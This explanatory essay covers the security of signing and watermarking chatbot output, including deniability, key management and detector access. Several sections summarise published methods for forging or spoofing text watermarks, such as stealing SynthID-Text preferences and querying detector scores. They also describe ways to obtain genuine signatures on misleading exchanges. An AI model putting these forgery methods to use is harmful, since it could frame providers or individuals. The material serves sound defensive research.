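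This is persuasive for an ordinary burglary, and the damage depends mostly on the delay before the signing keys are published. With monthly keys, the February thief could timestamp 41 days of chats and keep permanent proof of them. With KeyForge's 15-minute periods, a thief who copies the laptop once would have proof of about half an hour of chats.

The objection is serious when someone sees every record as it arrives. That could be spyware, but it could also be an employer that routes its staff's chatbot requests through its own server, or the operator of a router, which many software agents use. The employer or operator could timestamp each signed reply automatically, perhaps only to keep good business records, and every reply would then carry permanent proof of origin whatever the provider published later. The users would probably never find out. Publishing sooner would help little, because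 a program can timestamp a reply within a second.

Forge-on-request does help, because if the account holder could have obtained a valid signature on an invented chat at any moment, a timestamp shows only that somebody had the text on 11 February. *KeyForge* makes this argument about a mail server that logs and timestamps all the traffic it handles. The drawback is the same as before, since an honest customer couldn't prove a chat to an outsider either.

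Honest users can use the loophole too. A patient's software could automatically timestamp every signed answer as it arrives, giving the patient lasting evidence of bad medical advice even if they didn't suspect at the time that it was wrong. The software would have to store the timestamps somewhere other than the laptop that holds the chats, or a thief who copied the chats could copy the proof too.

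## How signatures and watermarks can be forged or made to mislead

Supporters of signing expect it to end fabricated quotations, because readers could doubt any quotation without a signed record. Critics reply that a mark people trust does more damage when it misleads them. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes several harms from forged watermarks. A provider can be blamed for text its model never wrote, and someone responsible for a harmful text can use the false mark to escape blame. If a watermark contains a customer's identity, a forger can also incriminate that customer.

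It is impractical to forge a digital signature without the secret key, but people can easily get genuine signatures on misleading exchanges. Watermarks can be misused in the same way, and researchers have also learned to forge them without any key.

### Genuine signatures on misleading exchanges

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Repeat this sentence exactly: Acme's brakes fail in the rain." The chatbot complies, the provider signs the exchange, and the user posts the answer with its signed record. The signature is valid and the model did write those words, but the claim came from the user.

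The table lists this trick and six others, with the parts of a signed record that help against each.

| Misleading use | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a dictated sentence | Input hash | The user can withhold the input |
| A genuine answer appears under another question | Input hash | The user can withhold the input |
| The user shows only a convenient excerpt | One hash over the whole answer | Separate hashes for each paragraph reopen the gap |
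| A router swaps the customer's question for its own | Input hash | The customer's software must have kept the original question |
| A developer hides instructions from the user | Hash of the full request | The user can't see what the developer added |
| The user asks many times and publishes the worst answer | Nothing | The other answers stay hidden |
| The provider names the wrong model | The signed model name, as evidence of a false claim | Someone still has to prove that the name is false |

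The input hash can reveal that a user dictated a sentence only if the reader has the input or can guess it. If the hash has no salt, the reader can test likely inputs, such as "Repeat this sentence exactly" followed by the sentence. A salt prevents this guessing and also protects private questions from attackers. Readers could instead ignore any signed answer shown without its question. That would stop most dictated quotations from misleading people, but an honest user could then prove what a chatbot had advised only by revealing everything they had told it.

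Salting each paragraph separately would let users prove that an excerpt is genuine, but it has a similar drawback. A user could reveal a paragraph that begins "Some people believe the treatment is useless" and withhold the next one, which explains why they are wrong. If the record included the number of paragraphs, readers would at least know that some were missing.

The hash must also cover everything the model read. If the provider stores the conversation and the user's software sends only the newest message, a hash of that message won't cover an earlier one asking the model to play a villain.

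Flores has the provider hash the whole request as it arrives, mainly to guard against routers that change it. Without that hash, a router could replace the customer's question with its own and return the provider's genuine signed answer. Every other check would succeed, even though the answer was to a different question.

The same hash gives users limited protection against hidden instructions. Suppose a shop builds a chatbot on a well-known provider's model and tells it never to mention a product recall. A customer who asks whether the product is safe gets a reassuring answer with the provider's signature. The shop's instructions change the hash of the request, but the customer can't tell from the mismatch whether they are harmless. If the provider hashed the shop's instructions separately, a court that ordered the shop to hand them over could check that it had received the real ones.

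Repeated attempts are harder to expose. If a model gives a shocking answer 2% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. The signed record of that answer is accurate in every field, but a reader may still conclude that the model usually answers this way.

If a provider lies about which model it used, adding more fields that the provider fills in won't prevent the lie. Even when every field is true, a signed answer can be wrong. Flores warns that users may take a valid signature as a guarantee, and asks software to present it as evidence of who produced the text, not of "correctness, safety, or identity of computation". A green tick beside a chatbot's medical advice would encourage this mistake.

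### Forging a text watermark

Someone who collects enough marked text can estimate the watermark's word preferences and imitate them without learning the key.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that, for less than $50 of queries at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, they could produce natural-looking text that detectors accepted as watermarked more than 80% of the time. One of the schemes they defeated was a leading design that other researchers had considered safe. They weren't aware of any watermark in public use at the time, so they believed that nobody could yet misuse the method.

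Google was using its SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini by the end of that year. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tried the same attack on a small open model to which they had added this watermark. After they collected 30,000 watermarked responses, only 4% of their attempts were both well written and accepted by a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 90,000 responses, the figure rose to 15%. At 800 tokens per response and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the two collections would cost about $240 and $720.

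SynthID-Text was harder to forge mainly because its preferences depend on the four preceding tokens. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on a similar scheme that used three, and 15% of the time when the researchers increased that to four. A forger has to learn separate preferences for each context, and there are far more sequences of four tokens than of three. The tournament reduced the success rate further, to 9%, and a rule that leaves tokens unmarked when their context has already occurred reduced it to 4%.

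The researchers had not adapted their attack to SynthID-Text, and they asked whether training a model on marked text would work better. An, Park and colleagues tried this in *DITTO* (October 2025). They trained a small model on marked text from a larger one, measured how the training changed the small model's word preferences, and added those changes to an unmarked model.

An and colleagues' forgeries fooled a SynthID-Text detector much more often in creative writing than in book reports. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector accepted at least 80% of the forged creative writing, compared with about 95% of genuinely marked text. It accepted only 1% to 8% of the forged book reports, hardly more than the 2% to 3% it accepted from unmarked models. An and colleagues conclude that a watermark is "no longer a reliable proof of origin". Their creative writing results support this better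 than their book report results do. They tested only 100 texts, and unlike the 2024 test, their rates count forgeries even if they are badly written.

Later forgery methods have needed less material. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes a method that needs 2,000 marked texts to match what an earlier one did with 10,000. In *RLSpoofer* (2026), Huang, Gong and colleagues used 100 pairs of unmarked passages and their marked rewrites to train a small model to rewrite other passages so that a detector would accept them as watermarked. Training took about an hour and a half on four graphics cards. The model succeeded 62% of the time on one scheme, compared with 6% for an earlier method trained on 10,000 pairs. They tested six schemes, but not SynthID-Text.

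Success rates can also exaggerate the threat, because a detector may accept text too poor to convince a reader. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one forging method and found that the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forged texts, but only 47% to 64% also met a standard for quality. The method needs the probabilities the victim model assigned to each word, which most large providers don't disclose.

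All these experiments used models that the researchers could run themselves, not the public versions of Gemini or Claude. They show that a watermark like Google's can be forged for some kinds of writing, but they didn't measure how often forgery succeeds against the real services. Anthropic marks text from its API, so a forger can buy as much marked text as they can afford.

Providers may be able to recognise some forgeries. A forger who learns from samples knows the watermark's pattern better for common phrases than for rare ones, and the key holder can look for this unevenness. Jovanović and colleagues ran such a test on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text. Given enough text, the test caught most forgeries, and it wrongly flagged genuine text about as often as they had predicted. They hadn't yet tried it on SynthID-Text forgeries from a model trained on watermarked text, which were the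 more successful kind in 2025.

Opening detectors to the public would also help forgers. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, showed that someone can build marked text piece by piece by checking a public detector's confidence score after each change. They propose adding noise to the score, always the same noise for the same text, so that repeated queries don't average it away. The risk of forgery gives OpenAI and Anthropic a security reason to restrict access to detectors, although most of the attacks from 2024 to 2026 described above didn't need one.

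### Changing a few words in marked text

The easiest forgery starts with genuine watermarked text. Designers make watermarks survive small edits, since they would be useless otherwise. A forger can therefore make a small edit that changes a passage's meaning and leaves the watermark in place.

Pang and colleagues took a watermarked passage that correctly described Alan Turing as a British scientist who was born in 1912 and died in 1954, and changed it to say he was an American who was born in 1950 and died in 1994. The detector's score stayed the same. They then had GPT-4 make many watermarked sentences false by changing fewer than three words in each. About 94% still passed as watermarked, and the researchers judged 92 of the 100 they read to be fluent and wrong. In another test, they could usually insert 40 or more offensive words into a 200-token passage without losing the watermark.

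This works because changing a few words barely lowers a passage's SynthID-Text score. Take a passage of 400 tokens in which every choice was as even as the one between "overcast" and "grey" in the earlier example. Its average score is 0.625, and the detection threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is about 0.558. Replacing one word affects at most five scores, which lowers the average only to about 0.623. A forger could replace about 40 widely spaced words before the average fell to the threshold. Real passages have fewer even choices, so the margin is smaller, but a forger may be able to reverse a passage's meaning just by deleting the word "not".

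Watermark detectors are poor at noticing edits to watermarked text. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four existing schemes on texts with reversed sentiment or with 5% to 10% of their tokens changed. At a 1% false alarm rate on intact text, no scheme caught more than 23% of the altered texts, and SynthID-Text caught at most 13%. Their version of SynthID-Text looked back only one token, so the usual setting of four might do somewhat better.

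One proposed scheme puts two marks in every word. The first depends only on the preceding token and survives most edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so an early change spoils it from that point on. If the detector finds both, the text is intact, and if it finds only the first, someone has altered it. The scheme caught between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts and recognised paraphrased text about as well as most existing schemes.

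An honest quotation that begins halfway through the answer would also lose the second mark, because the detector wouldn't have the earlier text. The detector can't tell a spelling correction from a reversal of the meaning. Feng and colleagues note that an edit in the last few words spoils only the end of the second mark, so their current test may miss the edit. The method also needs a secret key, so readers would still depend on whoever holds it.

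### Putting a real signature in the text

A publicly detectable watermark is an attempt to combine the strengths of both methods. Anyone can check it with a public key, as with a signature, and it travels with the words when someone copies them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bileve*, describe a version of a 2023 design by Fairoze and colleagues that works as follows:

1. The model writes the first 44 tokens normally.
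2. The provider hashes these tokens and signs the hash, which gives a signature of 256 bits.
3. For each of the next 256 tokens, the software chooses a likely word whose own hash equals the next bit of the signature, 0 or 1.
4. A reader's software recovers the bits from the words and checks the signature with the public key.

Someone who can check the mark can't produce it for a new opening passage. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this scheme recognised every unedited text and never flagged anyone else's, but it recognised none after random changes to 10% of the tokens. It also needs 300 tokens, or about 225 words, which is longer than many chatbot answers.

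The signature can also be exploited because it covers only the first 44 tokens. The later words encode the signature, one bit per word, and roughly half the vocabulary would encode the same bit. A forger can replace one of these words with another that has the same hash value, and the signature stays valid. Finding replacements that make sense takes effort, but the forger can test each one with the public tools.

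Bileve, the scheme that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds a second, statistical signal that survives editing. Together the two checks distinguish five cases.

| Signature | Statistical signal | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Not needed, because the provider doesn't dispute the text | The model wrote it |
| Valid | Unusually weak in one part | Someone probably swapped words there |
| Valid | Normal throughout | The model probably wrote it, even if the provider finds it offensive |
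| Invalid | Present | The model wrote it, and someone changed it |
| Invalid | Absent | It came from somewhere else |

This would help in a dispute over an offensive answer, because the provider couldn't simply blame a forger. In the researchers' tests, Bileve still recognised more than 99% of texts after changes to 10% of the tokens.

Feng and colleagues later ran the published software and found that the signature failed on 91% of unedited texts. A model writes in tokens, but the reader receives ordinary text. The reader's software may divide that text into different tokens, and the recovered bits are then wrong. When Feng and colleagues instead checked the model's original tokens, which a reader normally wouldn't have, every signature was valid.

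Bileve's text also had a perplexity of 62, compared with 10 for their own scheme. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another model to predict, and high values usually mean awkward writing. Zhou and colleagues had also measured higher perplexity, but human reviewers noticed no loss of quality. Checking one text took 144 seconds.

Anyone able to check the statistical signal could also forge it, which is not true of the signature. Checking the signal requires the sequence of random numbers that the provider used to generate the text, and a forger with this sequence could make a stranger's text look like edited model output. Publishing the sequence so that everyone can run both checks would therefore allow the kind of forgery that the signature was meant to prevent.

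Neither scheme solves the problem of dictated sentences, since the model would embed a valid signature in a long passage that it wrote at a user's request. Both would also make copied chats easier to authenticate, because a thief who had only the plain text of a 300-token answer could prove that it came from the model.

### A signature in the model's probabilities

A model's scores for possible next words lie on an ellipse specific to that model, so they can be used to check a provider's claim about which model answered. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* reports tests on four open models in which the scores always fell closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished one finished model from a version saved shortly before its training ended.

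Forging the signature means producing new scores that lie on the ellipse. The only known way to do this is to collect enough of the model's scores to work out the ellipse. Doubling the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token internally) multiplies the price of the queries by about eight and the computing time for the final calculation by 64. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for its smallest available model, about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at the price of GPT-4 Turbo. For a model of that size, the researchers estimate that the calculation would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used, but they extrapolated this from much smaller models and present it only as a rough guide.

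Forging is hard in practice, but there is no cryptographic guarantee that it will stay hard, and the paper leaves open whether someone will find a shortcut. A forger could also reuse genuine scores by collecting many sets from the real model and stringing together those whose most likely words spell out the sentence they want. Each set would pass the test. To catch this, a checker could search a database of everything the provider had produced, but the database might be too expensive to keep. The checker could also look for sets that don't fit their neighbours, since each set contains information about the text before it.

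The method helps only people who have the scores. In late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that disclosed them, and only for a few models. The method could still help a regulator that had the ellipses and suspected a provider of selling a cheaper model under a better one's name.

### Human writing with an AI mark

A forger can also try to discredit a person by making that person's work look machine-generated. A rival might do this to a novelist, or a student to a classmate.

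The closest measurements come from attacks that rewrite an existing passage so that a detector accepts it. In their 2024 experiments, Jovanović and colleagues succeeded about as often when they had to preserve a given text's meaning as when they wrote freely. Huang and colleagues counted a rewrite as successful only if it stayed close in meaning to the original, and reached a 62% success rate on one scheme. The passages they rewrote came from another AI model told to write like a person, so the figure is only a rough guide to what would happen with a novelist's work.

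These attacks can't watermark a text without changing its words, because the watermark lies in the choice of words. The forger is left with a paraphrase and has to convince people that the victim wrote it. That is difficult if the original is public, and easier if it is an unpublished draft or a leaked memo that few people have seen.

An attacker who wants to make someone's writing look AI-generated doesn't need to forge a watermark if people will accept a paraphrase as the victim's text. The attacker can ask Claude to reword the text, and the result will carry a genuine watermark because Claude chose the new words. Forgery is useful mainly for text the model would refuse to write, such as abuse or dangerous instructions, and in those cases the victim is the provider. An unforgeable watermark therefore does little to protect a person accused of using AI.

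The same trick can help people disown their words. Zhou and colleagues mention a case in which Tesla's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving safety might be deepfakes, an argument the court found suspicious. An executive facing a leaked memo could have a chatbot reword it, circulate the new version, and cite the detector's result as evidence that the memo was AI-generated. This would not fool anyone who had the original memo, but others might not know which version was real.

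A signed record can make human work look AI-written. For example, a reviewer could paste an unpublished essay into a chatbot and ask for an exact copy, which the provider would sign and date. Once the essay is published, the reviewer could show the signed copy, with its earlier date, and accuse the author of publishing a chatbot's work.

The author can answer by pointing to the input token count in the record. If it is more than 3,200, someone may have pasted in the essay, since a genuine request to write one would normally be much shorter, and the author can demand to see the input. This check works only if the count includes everything the model read, because the reviewer could instead have given it a file or a web address. Authors can also protect themselves by timestamping the draft on a public ledger before they send it to anyone.

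## Who holds the keys and what happens when they fail

Anyone who copies a provider's signing key can sign invented chats in the provider's name, and the signatures will pass every check. A signed record is therefore only as trustworthy as the provider's handling of its keys, from the day it signs the record for as long as anyone relies on it.

### Creating and using a signing key

The safest place for a key is a hardware security module, a device that creates the key, signs with it internally and never releases it. Sharif specifies one for the provider's root key, which lasts for years and signs only other keys. Sharif also suggests requiring several people to act together to use the root key.

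The keys that sign outputs are harder to protect because they are in constant use. Signing takes little compute. A provider that returns a billion answers a day has to sign about 11,600 a second, and *KeyForge* reports 27,000 Ed25519 signatures a second on one core of a 2017 laptop. But the answers come from many servers. If the servers share a key, someone who breaks into any of them may be able to copy it. If they send every hash to a central signing service instead, a fault there would leave all the provider's answers unsigned, and software that follows Flores's advice would reject them.

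In Sharif's design, each deployment (a copy of the model running in one place) creates its own key, which is certified by a longer-lived key for that family of models. A thief who steals one deployment's key can't sign for the others. This adds bookkeeping, since 1,000 deployments that change keys monthly use 12,000 keys a year. Each signed record also includes the deployment's name, and the sample name in the draft contains "us-east", from which a stranger could tell roughly where the server was.

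Keeping a signing key in a secure hardware module stops a thief from copying it but not from misusing it. An intruder who controls a server can have the module sign invented answers until the provider notices. The module could limit the damage by adding the time from its own clock to each signature, so the intruder couldn't choose the date.

### Retiring a key

Sharif has the provider publish each new key before using it, keep the old public key online for another 30 days, and then move it to the provider's own archive. Thirty days is enough for software that checks signatures on arrival. But a customer complaining about a year-old answer would have to ask the company they are complaining about for the key, unless someone had saved a copy, as people have done with old email keys. The March 2026 proposal avoids this by leaving every old key online.

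Under C2PA's specification, a checking tool rejects a signature once the signer's certificate has expired, unless the file carries a trusted timestamp. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a record's signature could fail before that period ends.

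Expiry dates on signatures inconvenience archivists but give little deniability. An expired signature still matches the public key, and a determined reporter can verify it by running the checking software with the clock set back, as diziet did with an email whose signature had expired.

### Why a stolen key casts doubt on old records

Whoever holds the key fills in the date on a signed record. A thief who copies a key on 10 March can sign an invented chat and date it 5 February. A genuine chat from 5 February would look the same, so nobody can trust either.

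If a signing key is stolen and the provider doesn't revoke it, readers will accept forgeries. If the provider does revoke it, Sharif's draft tells software to reject everything signed with that key, so honest customers lose their proof too. A provider that regretted a dangerous answer could therefore benefit from announcing a theft, because revoking the key would also invalidate the signature on that answer.

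If someone steals the provider's signing key, independent timestamps can still help distinguish some honest records from forgeries. The provider sends a hash of each signed record to a timestamp authority, a separate organisation that adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. The thief can get a forgery stamped, but the stamp will show the real time, so the forgery can't pass as a record stamped before the theft.

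| Record | Date in the record | Independent timestamp | Result if the provider revokes the key from 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5 February | 5 February | Accepted |
| Genuine | 5 February | None | Rejected |
| Genuine | 25 March | 25 March | Rejected |
| Forged | 5 February | 12 March | Rejected |

Under C2PA's specification, a signature with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation date stays valid, so the provider has to get that date right. If the provider sets it at 10 March but the key was stolen on 1 March, readers will accept forgeries the thief timestamped in those nine days. Choosing an earlier date to be safe would invalidate more genuine records.

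The timestamps must also come from someone whose key the thief doesn't have, so C2PA keeps a separate list of trusted timestamp authorities. Sharif mentions timestamp services as a remedy, but the draft's signature format has no field for a timestamp.

A provider with a billion records a day would need only one stamp a day. It could combine the day's records into a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the two below it, and have the authority stamp only the top hash. Proving that a record was in the tree takes one hash from each level. A billion records make 30 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof is 960 bytes.

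Quantum computers could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Sharif acknowledges that the draft's signature method would not resist them. Someone with a powerful enough machine could work out old secret keys from the public ones and backdate records. Only timestamps made with a method the machine couldn't break would then distinguish old records from new forgeries.

Golaszewski and colleagues point out that nothing in C2PA's signed data refers to the timestamp, so anyone who has the file can replace the stamp with a newer one. C2PA's security guidance gives the example of an attacker who restamps a video of someone making a statement before an important event, so that the statement seems to come after it. An attacker could also restamp a genuine record after the revocation date to get it rejected, and the owner would need an untouched copy to prove that it was signed earlier. Restamping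 doesn't help a key thief backdate a forgery, because the new stamp is always later than the original.

### Protection against theft makes proof last longer

According to the security guidance, people can validate signed information "indefinitely", even after the signer's credentials have expired or the signer has revoked them. This suits a news archive, but for someone whose chats a thief has copied, it means the proof never goes away. A stamp also defeats the purpose of publishing old keys, so a provider that stamped every chat would give thieves lasting proof that they would otherwise have to arrange themselves.

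The provider could avoid much of this by timestamping each day's hash tree and keeping the hashes that link each record to it. If a thief later stole the signing key, the provider could release the hashes for any customer who needed to prove a chat. Someone who stole a customer's laptop would have the signature but not the hashes linking the chat to the timestamp. But customers would again depend on the provider. To reduce that dependence, the provider could deposit a copy of the hashes with a third party.

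### Nikon's revoked certificates

In the best-documented failure so far, a camera signed an image that came from another camera, although nobody had stolen its key. In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs using Content Credentials. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack found a way round it within days. Horshack owned two of the cameras and had turned on signing in only one. He took a picture with the other, moved the memory card across, and used the signing camera's multiple-exposure mode, which can start from an existing image, to produce a signed version.

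According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack later got the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and emailed users to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their credentials along with Horshack. Timestamps could not have saved those credentials, because the flaw had been there from the start and no signatures predated it.

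Even then, some cameras could keep signing, because the certificate was removed only when the owner connected the camera to Nikon's cloud service. The common checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made them do so, his images failed verification. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November, report that months later one approved tool still showed the signature as valid and another showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

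C2PA makes the online check for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal which file someone is examining. A reporter checking a leaked chat would have the same worry. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that issuers publish a list of revoked certificates, which anyone could download and search privately, but C2PA's specifications forbid this. Sharif's draft has the provider post its revocation notices at a public address, which would work much like such a list.

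### Google's one-time keys

Google designed the signing system on its Pixel 10 phones to protect users' anonymity. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that if a phone signs all its photos with one key, anyone can tell that they came from the same phone. Someone who posted one photo under their own name and another anonymously could reveal that they posted both.

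Each key on a Pixel 10 signs exactly one image. The phone creates the keys in a security chip. Google issues a certificate for each key after verifying that the request came from a genuine phone and an approved app, without learning who owns the phone. The phone also timestamps the photos itself, using a protected clock that keeps running offline.

A thief who copied one of these keys could forge only one photo. But the privacy these keys provide also makes revocation harder. If Google can't tell which photos came from the same phone, it can't invalidate only the ones from a hacked phone. The phone's own timestamps are also less independent than an outside authority's, because a flaw in the phone's secure hardware might expose both the signing key and the clock.

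A hosted chatbot doesn't need one-time keys, because many users share each signing key and a match between two records is weak evidence of who was typing. It would need them if the provider gave each customer a separate key or put the model on the customer's device. A company that runs its own deployment under Sharif's design would also be easy to recognise from its key.

### Models on other people's computers

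Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud. Anthropic's text watermark works there too, but the company attaches signed credentials to files only where the platform offers Claude's file-generation features. Signing the text as well would raise the question of whose key to use:

- **The model developer's key, held by the cloud company.** The cloud company could then sign anything in the developer's name.
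- **The cloud company's own key.** The signature would show that, for example, Amazon vouched for the answer, but not that Anthropic did.
- **The developer's key, held by the developer.** The cloud company could send over only a hash to keep the text private, but the developer would then be signing something it hadn't seen.

Sharif's design offers a way round this. Secure hardware in the cloud company's data centre creates the key, and the developer certifies it after checking the hardware's evidence of what code it is running. Readers would still depend on that hardware, and Tsyrulnikov's draft describes its limits.

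Signing keys are harder to protect when a model runs on the user's own computer, because the user can often extract any key in the software. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this. Under the EU code, companies should keep their private signing keys confidential except where the setting doesn't allow it, "for example in a local deployment scenario".

The exception does less harm than a leaked camera key, which lets deceivers certify a fake photo as real. These signatures certify that AI made something, and few deceivers want that label on their work. Someone could still use a leaked key to discredit a genuine photo, or to blame the developer for an image that its software never made. Developers can limit the damage by giving local software separate keys, so that a leak doesn't affect the outputs of their own servers. C2PA's security guidance likewise advises against using one key for several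 tools.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a signing key included with it wouldn't stay secret, and a valid signature would prove nothing about who made the text. A company that hosts the model could sign outputs with its own key to show that it vouched for them. Readers could also run the same model on the same question to see whether an answer was plausible, though an exact match would be unlikely because models normally pick their words partly at random. The EU code normally requires companies to prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but open-source developers need only advise against it in their documentation. The code's separate requirement to mark outputs still applies to them.

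### Why watermark keys are harder to replace

Anyone with the public key can check a digital signature but can't create one. In watermarks such as SynthID-Text, the same key is used to add the watermark and to detect it, because anyone who can work out which words score well can also choose them. A company that released its full detector as a program would therefore let others forge its watermark.

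The watermarking key has to be wherever the model picks its words, so it is exposed on cloud companies' servers unless secure hardware shields it. If it leaks, the AI company can start using a new key but can't simply drop the old one, because the EU code requires detectors to keep recognising text marked earlier. Since a SynthID-Text mark contains no date, a forger with the old key could make text in 2030 that looked like genuine output from 2026.

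Changing keys regularly also makes detection less accurate, because the detector has to test each passage against every key. If each test wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text, a detector with 12 monthly keys would wrongly flag about 11%. To bring the total back to 1%, the company would have to lower each test's false positive rate to about 0.08%, and the detector would then miss more marked text.

### How open detectors should be

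A company can let people use a detector on its website without giving them the key. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much this would help an attacker. They tested several watermarks, including one based on Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal, setting the detection thresholds to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked texts. To remove the mark, they had another model rephrase marked answers. To forge it, they replaced up to 10% of the words in human-written answers. The table gives their results for the Aaronson method with a single key.

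| What the attacker can see | Marks removed by rephrasing | Marks forged by changing words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no for the whole text | 81.4% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 56.3% |

A detector that answers only yes or no gives forgers very little information. One that reports a precise score for the whole text is nearly as dangerous as one that scores every token, because an attacker can replace a word and see how the score changes. This fits the earlier finding by Pang and colleagues that forgers can exploit a detector's confidence score.

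A forger could still submit different versions of a text until the detector wrongly accepted one. That would take about 1,000 attempts at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 100 at 1%. An open detector therefore needs a strict threshold and a limit on queries, which the EU code encourages.

Milis and colleagues also propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The software picks one at random for each token, and the company publishes one key and keeps the other secret. Genuine text scores about equally on both. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a mark raises only the public score, and the company can spot the imbalance. The researchers' strongest forgeries almost always fooled the detector, but comparing the two scores caught most of them.

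A newspaper with only the public key would still accept the forgery unless it asked the company. It could detect only half the signal with that key, so it would need longer texts. A forger who learned from samples of marked text, as in the attacks on SynthID-Text, would imitate both halves and might pass the test.

*VOW* (2026) describes a way to keep the key secret while letting outsiders verify a detection result. The person checking a text scrambles its words before sending them, and the company computes the key-dependent values without learning what the text contains. Another reader can later confirm the result without the key or the company's help. This would suit a reporter who didn't want to show the company a leaked document. But the result means little if a forger built the text using feedback from the detector, which the researchers managed to do against all three detectors they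 attacked.

These experiments weaken the security argument for keeping detectors private, at least when a detector gives only a yes or no. The strongest forgeries against SynthID-Text used samples of marked text and needed no detector. Inaccuracy is a better reason to restrict access, because members of the public may take a positive result as proof.

The question is becoming urgent because companies that signed the code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each company's system in turn. Companies can choose among options that include a standard way to query one another's detectors, a shared detector that any signatory can join, and a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

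Checking unmarked plain text against ten detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 10% of the time. A signpost pointing to a single detector would avoid this. But a publicly readable signpost would also let anyone learn that the text probably came from a particular company's model, which the restrictions on text detectors are meant to prevent.

Routing queries between companies fits the restrictions better, because each company can still decide whom to answer. A newsroom with approved access could then check a passage once instead of checking with each provider, but the public still could not check text.

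## Whether deniability protects anyone in practice

The case against signing assumes that a stolen chat does less harm when nobody can prove it is genuine. That is true only if people doubt chats that lack proof. Researchers have tested this with phone messages and found that people tend to believe what they see on a screen.

### What a signature adds to belief

Suppose the reporter reads the stolen chats, considers the source and decides they are 60% likely to be genuine, which is odds of 3 to 2. A valid signature multiplies those odds by how many times more common it is on genuine chats than on fakes. If every genuine chat has one, but only one fake in 10,000 does because the forger would need the provider's secret key, the signature multiplies the odds by 10,000, to 15,000 to 1, and the reporter can be 99.99% sure.

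Now suppose the provider has published its old signing key, so anyone could have made the signature. A competent forger would add one, so the signature is as common on fakes as on genuine chats, and the reporter's belief stays at 60%, as it would if the provider had never signed anything. Deniability removes the extra proof but gives the reporter no reason to think the chats are fake.

| Reporter's belief beforehand | With a signature only the provider could make | With a signature anyone could make |
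|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 10% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 60% |
| 95% | Over 99.99% | 95% |

The signature matters most when the reporter distrusts the source, and less when the chats contain many details to check. Suppose the reporter is 60% sure the chats are genuine, and one of them mentions a clinic appointment. A genuine chat would pass a check of this detail 90% of the time, and a fake 15% of the time. If the detail is right, the odds that the chats are genuine rise sixfold to 9 to 1, and the reporter is 90% sure without any signature.

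Signing everything would also change how people see an unsigned chat. Suppose thieves with genuine chats fail to produce the signed record 30% of the time, and forgers practically always fail. A missing record would then lower the reporter's belief that a chat is genuine from 60% to 31%. This would help someone whose "chats" a forger had invented. If the provider signed nothing, the reporter's belief would stay at 60% for invented chats as well as genuine ones.

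### How people judge messages that anyone could fake

In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues asked 1,200 people in the US to imagine being jurors at a governor's bribery trial. The evidence was a screenshot of a text message. Each participant saw one of six defences, then said whether the governor had taken the bribe and how they would vote.

In the first survey, of 600 people, one group saw only a statement that the screenshot was fake. In that group, 66% thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and 5% thought the governor probably hadn't. One in ten said the bare denial made them more suspicious. Yet about 70% of all participants had faked a screenshot before or believed they could.

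The other groups saw evidence that someone could have faked the message. Some read statements by cryptographers that the app left no proof of who wrote the message, and others learned that the governor's app let users edit any conversation. Between 13% and 29% of each group believed the accusation, and belief was lowest among people who could try the editing tool. Most of the change was towards uncertainty, and the most common answer in each of these groups was that guilt and innocence were equally likely. Nearly all the undecided people voted "not guilty".

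A second survey of 600 people confirmed that trying the tool was more persuasive than the experts' statements. If a provider simply doesn't sign its outputs, its users can make something like the experts' argument, that there is no proof. But a user could also show people how to alter a chatbot conversation in an ordinary browser, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab did, which would probably be more persuasive.

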